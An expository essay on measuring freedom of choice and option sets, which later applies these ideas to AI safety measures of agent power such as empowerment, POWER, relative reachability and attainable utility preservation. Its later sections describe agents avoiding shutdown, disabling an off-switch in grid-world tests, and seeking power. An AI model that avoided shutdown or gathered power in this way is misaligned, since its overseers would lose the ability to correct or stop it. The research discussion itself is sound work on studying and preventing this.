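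Suppose the options are ways of getting to work. By indifference, a train alone offers as much freedom as a blue car alone. Adding a red car to both keeps them equal, so the train and the red car together offer as much freedom as the two cars. Swapping one option at a time in this way shows that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom. The train and the blue car together offer more freedom than the train alone, and still do if we add the same further options to both sets. So a larger set always offers more freedom than a smaller one, and only the number of options matters.

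Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle". According to van Hees's *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (2004), they took their theorem as a reason to reject or weaken one of its axioms, and suspected that the independence axiom was the problem.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, instead traces the result to indifference. If the axioms require only that a second option never reduce freedom, they allow one other ranking, in which all sets tie. If, in addition, independence applies to adding options but not to removing them, the axioms also allow counting options up to a limit, such as five, and ignoring the rest. Foster regards this weaker form of independence as fundamental to the idea of freedom.

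### A second car

The car example is a counterexample even to the weaker form. Most people would say that a train and a red car offer more choice than a blue car and a red car. The train alone ties with the blue car alone, so adding the red car to each has to break the tie. Counting up to a limit doesn't help, because both sets contain two options. Giving each option a fixed weight doesn't help either, because the red car should add a lot of choice to the train and very little to the blue car.

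Entropy runs into the same difficulty. Someone who uses a blue car and a train equally often has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69. Adding a bicycle and using all three equally often raises it to ln 3, about 1.10. Adding a red car instead has exactly the same effect if the two cars count as different options. If they count as identical, equal use of the three vehicles means going by car two-thirds of the time, which gives

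−(2/3) ln(2/3) − (1/3) ln(1/3) ≈ 0.64

This is less than before the second car was added. The maximum geometry-aware entropy is still ln 2, which the person reaches by taking the train half the time and either car the other half. If the cars have a similarity of 0.9 instead, the maximum rises to 0.72.

Economists encountered the problem of duplicates when studying choice. In 1960 Gerard Debreu used duplicate options as a counterexample to R. Duncan Luce's model, in which people choose each option with probability proportional to a fixed value. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) describe the problem with a yellow bus, a red bus and a train. A person offered any two of these might choose each half the time. Luce's model then predicts that the person will take the train a third of the time when offered all three, but someone who doesn't care about the colour of a bus would still take the train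 half the time. A person's choices can thus reveal which options that person treats as the same, although another person may care about the colour.

Entropy also differs from freedom of choice because it depends on how often someone uses each option. In *Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe distinguish diversity as richness, which adding something can never reduce, from diversity as heterogeneity, which adding many copies of one thing can reduce, as the second car did above. They classify entropy as a measure of heterogeneity and object that it usually depends on a quite arbitrary division into types.

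### Distances between options

Pattanaik and Xu later proposed dividing the options into the fewest groups whose members are all similar to one another, and counting the groups. A blue car, a red car and a train then form two groups. Van Hees objects that this ignores degrees of difference. A blue train and a red bus form two groups, just as a blue train and a glass of red wine do.

Another approach measures how far apart the options are and ranks sets by their most distant pair. Van Hees applies this to free speech, with opinions arranged from left to right. By this measure, people who may express only the two most extreme opinions have as much freedom as people who may express those and everything in between. Van Hees finds this odd. Marlies Ahlert, who proposed a related measure, accepts the consequence and argues that the extremes mainly determine freedom of speech.

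Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, builds the diversity of a whole set from the distances between pairs. In the basic version of the formula, a new option x adds its distance to the closest option already in the set S:

v(S with x) = v(S) + min d(x, y), over all y in S

Suppose a single option has a value of 1, the two cars are 0.1 apart, and every other pair of vehicles is 1 apart. The blue car and the train then have a diversity of 2. Adding the red car raises it to 2.1, while adding the bicycle instead raises it to 3. These values match the intuition only because someone set the distance between the cars to 0.1.

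The basic formula also works only for certain distances. Suppose the options are holidays of one, two and three weeks, and the distance between them is the difference in length. If the one-week holiday counts as 1, adding two weeks and then three contributes 1 each time, for a total of 3. Adding three weeks before two contributes 2 and then 1, for a total of 4. As Nehring and Puppe explain, the order makes no difference only if the two largest distances among any three options are always equal. Evolutionary trees can provide such distances, since two species that split recently are equally far from a third that split off earlier. *What to Preserve*, a 1993 follow-up, applied the theory to deciding which crane species to protect, but holidays and vehicles have no family tree to determine their distances.

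Weitzman also developed a more general formula for other distances. Nehring and Puppe object that with this formula an option can add more diversity to a large set than to a smaller set within it, even though adding something new should become harder as a set grows.

Van Hees shows that the difficulty extends beyond one formula. He keeps the axiom of indifference but replaces independence with a rule that accounts for distance. If two sets offer equal freedom, a new option should add more freedom to the set it is farther from. If one set already offers more freedom, it should still offer more after the new option is added to both, as long as the option is at least as far from it as from the other set. Distance to a set again means distance to its closest member.

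These rules contradict each other for holidays of one to four weeks:

| Step | Adding three weeks, then two | Adding two weeks, then three |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {1} ties with {4} | {1} ties with {4} |
| After one addition | {1, 3} beats {3, 4} | {2, 4} beats {1, 2} |
| After both additions | {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4} | {2, 3, 4} beats {1, 2, 3} |

The last row compares the same two sets in both columns, with opposite results. Using the farthest member instead of the closest leads to a similar contradiction.

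Adding up an option's distances to all members of the set avoids the contradiction but gives near-duplicates too much weight. Suppose someone can take a holiday of 10 or 20 days. A 9-day option differs from these by 1 and 11 days, a total of 12, while a 15-day option differs by 5 days from each, a total of 10. The 9-day holiday would therefore add more freedom, even though it is almost the same as the 10-day one. Van Hees concludes that the way one measures the distance from an option to a set is crucial. He leaves open whether diversity can be measured, since weaker axioms allow other rankings.

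### Attributes and their weights

Nehring and Puppe start from attributes instead of distances. Each attribute A has a weight λ, and the diversity of a set is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its members has:

v(S) = Σ λ(A), over all attributes A found in S

An attribute counts once, however many members share it. Whales and rhinoceroses are both mammals, for example, so the diversity of the pair is less than the sum of their separate values.

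In the transport example, suppose that being a car, a train or a bicycle has a weight of 1, and that only the cars are blue or red. If each colour has a weight of 0.05, the red car adds 0.05 to a set that already contains the blue car, while the bicycle adds 1. If each colour has a weight of 1, both add 1. The table compares the measures.

| Measure | Blue car and train | With red car | With bicycle | What someone has to decide |
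|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 2 | 3 | 3 | Which options to list separately |
| Groups of similar options | 2 | 2 | 3 | Which pairs are similar |
| Weitzman's basic formula | 2 | 2.1 | 3 | How far apart each pair is |
| Attributes, with minor colours | 2.05 | 2.1 | 3.05 | Which attributes count, and how much |
| Attributes, with major colours | 3 | 4 | 4 | Which attributes count, and how much |

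Attributes can capture differences that pairwise distances miss. Suppose someone is choosing among four flats, which may have a garden, a lift, a balcony or a garage. Here are two possible lists of flats:

| First list | Second list |
|---|---|
| None of these | None of these |
| Balcony and garage | Balcony and garage |
| Garden and balcony | Garden and balcony |
| Lift and balcony | Garden and garage |

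In both lists, any two flats differ in exactly two features, so all the distances are the same. But only the first list includes a flat with a lift. Nehring and Puppe use an abstract version of this example to show that distances alone can't always determine diversity.

Using attributes requires more judgements than using distances. Any group of options might share an attribute that matters, so 20 options allow over a million possible attributes, compared with 190 pairwise distances. Nehring and Puppe reduce the number by assuming a structure, such as a biological classification or an ordering along a line. This makes the method practical, but someone must still decide which structure fits and how much weight to give each attribute.

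### Freedom and the value of options

Van Hees reports a different objection to counting, which Amartya Sen made in 1990. Sen argued that a person's freedom of choice depends partly on their preferences. Counting treats a single excellent option and a single terrible one as equal. Van Hees replies that preferences affect how valuable a person's freedom is, but not how much freedom they have.

A single known preference doesn't solve the problem of duplicates. Foster describes Jill, a graduate whose favourite profession is civil engineering. If we judge her options by the best one, she is as well off when engineering is the only profession open to her as when others are open too. The other professions have value on this approach only if her preferences might turn out differently.

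Foster therefore considers every preference Jill might have. One set of options offers at least as much freedom as another if, under each of these preferences, its best option is at least as good. Whether two cars that differ only in colour count as different options then depends on which preferences are possible. If none of them depends on colour, the second car adds nothing, but if Jill might strongly prefer red, it can add a lot.

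Kenneth Arrow proposed giving each possible preference a probability and averaging the value of the best option in a set. Foster points out that this can reduce to counting the options if all logically possible rankings of them are equally likely. Suppose the options are a blue car, a red car, a train and a bicycle. A set is worth 1 if it contains the person's favourite and 0 otherwise. If each option is equally likely to be the favourite, any set of two is worth 1/2. But this application of the principle of indifference treats the two cars as unrelated. If we instead treat a car, a train and a bicycle as equally likely to be the favourite, and split the car's share equally between the colours, the two cars together are worth 1/3, while the red car and the train are worth 1/2.

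Sen links well-being to the freedom to choose what one has reason to desire. Sugden (2006), in *What We Desire, What We Have Reason to Desire*, explains that actual desires can be an unreliable guide because people adapt them to their circumstances. Sen looks to democratic politics for help in applying this account. A public debate could settle that access to a train matters more than the colour of a car, but the resulting measure of freedom would then depend on a judgement about which options are worth having.

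The philosopher Ian Carter thinks such judgements should stay out of the measure. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), he argues that people value freedom as such, not only for the particular things it lets them do, and so want to know how much of it there is. A measure that gives more weight to better options measures people's other values and makes the idea of overall freedom redundant. Carter proposes to measure freedom by the physical dimensions of the actions that nobody prevents a person from performing, taking into account which actions the person can perform together.

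Sugden (2003), in *Opportunity as a space for individuality*, agrees that opportunity is valuable but argues that it cannot be measured. According to Carter's summary, Sugden's reason is that there is no value-neutral way to measure action. Carter replies that a measure can be "value-free", meaning that its definition contains no ethical terms, even if people adopt it for ethical reasons.

The distinction answers the objection that freedom can't be measured, but someone still has to choose the measure. Raising a hand to vote for a proposal is almost the same movement as raising it a minute later to vote against it. Parking at one end of a street differs much more, physically, from parking at the other. Someone who thinks the choice of how to vote matters more will want a different measure, and Carter can defend his own only by giving reasons for preferring physical differences.

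Any list of options also leaves out some opportunities. Sugden (2010) argues in *Opportunity as Mutual Advantage* that measures based on the contents of an option set miss open-ended aspects of opportunity that liberals should value. For instance, people can come up with a new use for a bicycle or arrange a trade nobody had anticipated. Better weights or distances for the listed options can't capture these unlisted opportunities.

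### When one set contains another

If a town opens a railway line and people can still do everything they could before, their new set of options contains the old one. The new set therefore ranks at least as high on any measure that never falls when options are added. Counting, the attribute measure and Foster's comparison over possible preferences all meet this condition, whether or not cars that differ only in colour count as different options.

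The condition excludes some measures, such as the average distance between options, which can fall when someone adds a near-duplicate. More options can also make a person worse off if choosing among them takes time or effort, or if someone else does the choosing. In Foster's example, a mortal enemy picks from the list, so every added option is a risk. The comparison is reliable only if the person controls the choice and we're asking about freedom, not overall welfare.

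Ranking sets of options by inclusion leaves most pairs unranked. For example, a set with a train, a bicycle, a bus and a boat doesn't rank above a set with only a blue car, because it doesn't contain the blue car. Almost anyone would say that the larger set offers more choice, but a single missing option keeps it from ranking higher, however many others it has.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this becomes a problem. Suppose there are n possible options, and we form two sets by flipping a separate coin for each option and each set. The chance that one set contains the other, including the case where they are equal, is

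2(3/4)ⁿ − (1/2)ⁿ

| Possible options | Chance that inclusion ranks the two sets |
|---|---|
| 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.6% |
| 50 | About one in a million |

Real option sets aren't random, and a reform that only removes a restriction can produce a new set that clearly includes the old one. But most changes add some options and remove others. For example, someone who moves from a village to a city may gain access to a theatre and lose access to a lake.

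Considering all possible preferences doesn't help either. Two sets can rank the same way under every preference only if one contains the other. Otherwise, each set has an option the other lacks, and somebody might prefer that option to everything else. Foster cites the "severe incompleteness" of ranking by inclusion and the "profound arbitrariness" of counting as reasons to include information about which options people want.

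Merging options can make more sets comparable by inclusion. If blue and red cars count as the same option, a set with a red car and a train contains everything in a set with only a blue car. If the colour matters, neither set contains the other. Any inclusion that holds between the detailed lists still holds after merging, so those comparisons don't depend on which options are merged. The additional comparisons depend on whether it is right to ignore the colour.

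## Do formal measures of an agent's power avoid the problem?

AI safety researchers also compare sets of options, usually under the name "power". One of their concerns is that an agent that keeps or gains options may be harder to stop once its designers notice a mistake, since a machine can pursue almost any goal better while it is switched on. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a version of this for optimal agents in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Shutdown leaves an agent in one state forever, so if the agent could instead settle in several other states, most reward functions make avoiding shutdown the better long-run choice.

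Side effects are another concern. A robot told to cross a room quickly may break a vase, and its designers can't list everything it should leave alone. They can instead penalize it for reducing its future options, but the penalty has to reflect which options it lost. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, also want to track how much power people keep as AI systems take over more decisions.

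Each proposed measure of an agent's power depends on a list of sensor readings, states or goals that someone has to draw up, though none requires a distance between images or embeddings.

### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005. It treats the environment as a communication channel: the agent sends a message by choosing actions and reads it in its own sensors some steps later. As *Empowerment* (2013) explains in an introduction to the subject, empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

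E(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here A is a sequence of n actions starting in state s, S′ is the sensor state afterwards, and the maximum is over all ways of randomizing the actions. The agent may never actually choose actions in the way that achieves this maximum. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses that empowerment concerns potential actions, whereas state entropy describes what one policy does.

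If every action has a definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach. A robot that can reach any of four rooms has an empowerment of log 4, or 2 bits in base 2. Renumbering the rooms doesn't change this, because empowerment is measured as mutual information, which doesn't depend on coordinates. But if two of the rooms look the same to the robot's camera, its empowerment falls to log 3, or 1.58 bits. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out that influence counts only if the agent can observe it.

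By contrast, an irrelevant lamp raises empowerment by 1 bit if the robot has time to switch it and the camera can see it. Doubling the number of rooms has the same effect. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of what to include explicit, using a matrix that selects which components of the state count. Watching a screen of random noise increases observation entropy but not empowerment, because the agent can't control which image the screen will show.

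Designers also choose n, the number of steps over which they measure empowerment. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which empowerment keeps changing as n alternates between even and odd, so it never converges.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that irrelevant influence can badly mislead an assistant. Their robot can help a person for three steps by either unlocking a board of seven switches that affect nothing else or letting the person bring about any of four goals. They measure empowerment by counting every distinguishable sequence of states. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8³ sequences, or 9 bits. With the goals, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none, which gives 13 sequences, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment therefore unlocks the board, and the person can't reach any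 of the goals.

A measure by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, which the paper compares with empowerment, starts from goals instead:

log Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum runs over a list of goals, and C(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g by pursuing it. The exponent ζ sets how heavily the measure weights reliable success. The switchboard now gets the lowest possible score, and the four goals get 2 bits. But splitting one goal into two equally achievable versions raises the score to log 5, or 2.32 bits. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge, a different list of goals gives different numbers.

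Independence from labels can also be a weakness. Suppose an assistant swaps a person's controls, so that trying for either of two goals produces the other. In the paper's example, the normal controls achieve the intended goal 90% of the time and the swapped controls never do. The mutual information between the person's goal and the outcome is 0.9 bits in both cases.

### Which options did the agent lose?

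Empowerment measures how many options an agent has without identifying them. If a robot destroys one object and puts another in its place, it may be able to reach as many states as before, so penalizing a loss of empowerment would miss the damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore compare reachability state by state:

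d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The agent's current state is s, and s′ is a baseline, such as the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. R(s; x) is the highest expected value of γ^T that any policy can achieve, where T is the number of steps from s to x. It equals e^(−d), where d is the successor distance from s to x. With γ = 1, it is the highest probability of ever reaching x.

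In a grid world, an agent could take a short path that pushed a box permanently into a corner, or a longer one that left the box movable. A penalty based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state did not distinguish the two paths, because neither allowed an exact return. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer path.

The average gives equal weight to every state on the list S. Suppose a robot can irreversibly break a vase or jam a useless dial with 1,000 positions. We ignore everything else, set γ to 1 and compare each action with doing nothing.

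| How the state describes the dial | Penalty for breaking the vase | Penalty for jamming the dial |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.5 | 0 |
| Upper or lower half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All 1,000 positions | 0.5 | 0.999 |

Breaking the vase always removes half the states, but jamming the dial removes none, half or nearly all of them, depending on the description. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states in larger environments, and weighting states differently because people care about some much more than others. The weights could come from human feedback. A designer could then give the dial almost no weight, but that judgement would have to come from outside the formula.

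*Conservative Agency*, by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), replaces the list of states with a list of goals. The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions, and the penalty for action a is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest expected discounted reward the agent could get under the i-th reward function after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The method, attainable utility preservation, scales the penalty and subtracts it from the task reward. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one reward function per state, except that it penalizes only losses.

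Penalizing gains in what an agent can achieve, as well as losses, makes it less likely to resist correction. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve much more if it disables the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would ignore that gain. In tests that compared the agent's situation with one in which it had never acted, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents disabled the switch when either method penalized only losses, but not when it penalized changes in both directions.

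The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble the designers' intended goal. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated reward functions were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to increase and decrease together. But they drew a separate random reward for each state, so the result still relies on a list of states, and these simple worlds had few irrelevant details that the list could include.

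The designer must also choose how heavily to weight the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts this weight during use, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but someone must still define which outcomes are undesirable.

### Two copies of one state

POWER, the measure from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, averages over a distribution of reward functions R:

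POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest expected discounted reward that an agent starting in s can get under R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control where it starts, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. The formula is close to Arrow's proposal to average the value of a person's best option over possible preferences.

Suppose an agent can go directly to either of two final states and stay there, and each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. POWER is then the expected value of the larger reward. In general, the largest of n such numbers is below x with probability xⁿ, so its average is

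∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1)

With two final states, POWER is 2/3. If we describe one of them in more detail, as a room where the agent can leave a useless lamp on or off, there are three final states, and with independent rewards POWER rises to 3/4. If the two versions of the room always have the same reward, POWER stays at 2/3. Drawing separate rewards means assuming that the agent's goals may depend on the lamp as much as on the choice of room.

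The effect can be much larger. Suppose the robot with the vase and the dial can stay in any state, and γ is close to 1. If the description leaves out the dial, breaking the vase lowers POWER from 2/3 to 1/2, and jamming the dial doesn't change it. If the description includes all 1,000 dial positions with independent rewards, breaking the vase lowers POWER by only 0.0005, because 1,000 states remain to choose from. Jamming the dial leaves two states and lowers POWER by about 0.33. Attainable utility preservation has the same problem if its auxiliary rewards are random in this way, because its average penalties for the two actions are then roughly proportional to these losses.

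### Is a distribution over goals easier to justify?

There is a good case for choosing a distribution over goals instead of a metric on states, because people want options for what they might do with them, and designers can learn something about that. A company that sells household robots, for example, can look at what its customers ask for. If hardly any request depends on the lamp, two versions of the room that differ only in the lamp get nearly the same reward, and being able to reach both adds almost nothing to POWER. Designers have no comparable record for setting a metric on states, such as how many degrees of elbow movement equal a centimetre of movement by a block.

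Turner and colleagues also prove results that don't rely on a particular distribution. These results compare two states where everything an agent can usefully do from the first has a counterpart among the things it can do from the second. Across all the ways of reassigning any reward function's rewards among the states, the second state, which has more options, has higher POWER at least as often as it has lower POWER. Their theorems, which also cover distributions of reward functions, use "most reward functions" in this sense.

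These results still depend on how the designer divides the states. Suppose one door leads to room A and another to room B, which contains a lamp, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for being in A. If the designer includes the lamp in the state, this reward can be assigned to A, B with the lamp on, or B with the lamp off, and going through the door to B gives more POWER in two of the three cases. If the designer leaves the lamp out, there are only two cases and the doors tie. Turner and colleagues also note that counting all reassignments equally is an assumption, since some may be much more likely than others.

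In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks what we can predict about an agent's choices without knowing its goals. Each situation offers the agent a set of lotteries, which assign a probability to every outcome. If one set contains another, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the larger set. This holds for every distribution of goals that treats all outcomes alike. The result is another version of ranking by inclusion, and Tarsney concedes that real choices will rarely, if ever, meet the condition that one set contains the other.

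Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations can predict choices under every such distribution. The proof compares two situations, shown here with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. The table gives the best expected value in each situation for two kinds of goals.

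| What the agent wants | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome | 1 | 0.83 |
| To get one good outcome | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent prefers the first situation if it is easy to please and the second if it is hard to please. So we can't tell which situation gives more power if we know only that the distribution treats all outcomes alike. Tarsney concludes that a complete ranking of situations by power, if it is to be useful for prediction, requires information about where the agent's goals come from.

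Another difficulty is deciding what counts as an outcome. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent with random desires tends to prefer actions that allow more choices later, but that this differs from seeking power or survival. In one example, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Each number of rounds produces a different history, and each history has its own random value. Most of these histories begin with a round of roulette, so the agent will probably play.

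The result depends on treating those histories as different outcomes. If the description recorded only whether the agent ends up alive or dead, an agent that preferred life would take the safe option at once, and one that preferred death would play. Random desires would then make the two choices equally likely. Gallow defends the detailed description by arguing that a real agent may care about any difference. This is reasonable for predicting an agent we know nothing about, but it also counts every difference that nobody cares about.

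Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent need not pursue power just because it would be useful. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank, because they also care about other people and the law. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the action that leads to more POWER (3/4 instead of 2/3) is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the others it is a detour. These points weaken predictions about agents' behaviour, but a designer can still use POWER to measure what an agent could do.

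### State coverage as a proxy for power

Mutual information can be written as a difference, which shows when high state entropy indicates that an agent has many options:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

The last term measures the variety that comes from chance, so it is zero in a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state. The highest entropy that any policy can achieve over the states at step n then equals the agent's empowerment, provided both use the same description of states. Coverage objectives usually pool visits from many steps, so the two match less closely in practice, but a policy that visits a wide range of states in such an environment still shows that the agent has many options.

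State coverage and power can differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent spends each run in one of 100 rooms, which a machine picks at random in one environment and the agent picks in another. The table gives the entropy of the agent's visits over many runs, and its empowerment and POWER at the start of a run, with independent random rewards for the rooms.

| Who picks the room | Entropy of visits | Empowerment | POWER |
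|---|---|---|---|
| The machine, at random | 6.6 bits | 0 | 0.50 |
| The agent, all rooms equally often | 6.6 bits | 6.6 bits | 0.99 |
| The agent, always the same room | 0 | 6.6 bits | 0.99 |

State entropy is the same in the first two rows even though the agent controls nothing in the first. It differs between the last two rows, even though the agent has the same options in both and only its policy changes. Taking the maximum over all policies would remove that difference, but it still wouldn't reflect the agent's lack of control in the first row.

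Coverage also counts states that the agent can no longer reach. A robot that visits 100 rooms and then falls into a pit has still covered 100 rooms, but its empowerment in the pit is zero. Empowerment and POWER measure what the agent can do from a given state, so both drop when the robot falls in. For the same reason, coverage makes a poor impact penalty. If a robot breaks a vase and then explores a new corridor, its coverage goes up.

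Coverage has the advantage of recording what an agent has actually done. POWER assumes that the agent can find the best policy for every reward. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy buys the winning lottery ticket, but it would be wrong to say that a person therefore has the power to win. They propose a second version of POWER, based on the policy that the agent would actually follow for each reward. Calculating it requires knowing how the agent would respond to many different goals, whereas coverage requires only a record of the states visited. That record doesn't show whether the agent reached a state by skill or luck, but researchers can test this by asking the agent to return there.

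Coverage is also easier to calculate than channel capacity, which takes a lot of computation, or exact relative reachability, which requires comparing all pairs of states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that two earlier methods for helping people or other agents approximated empowerment by the diversity of reachable final states. This is sensible when outcomes are predictable, but measuring diversity again requires deciding which final states differ, and by how much.
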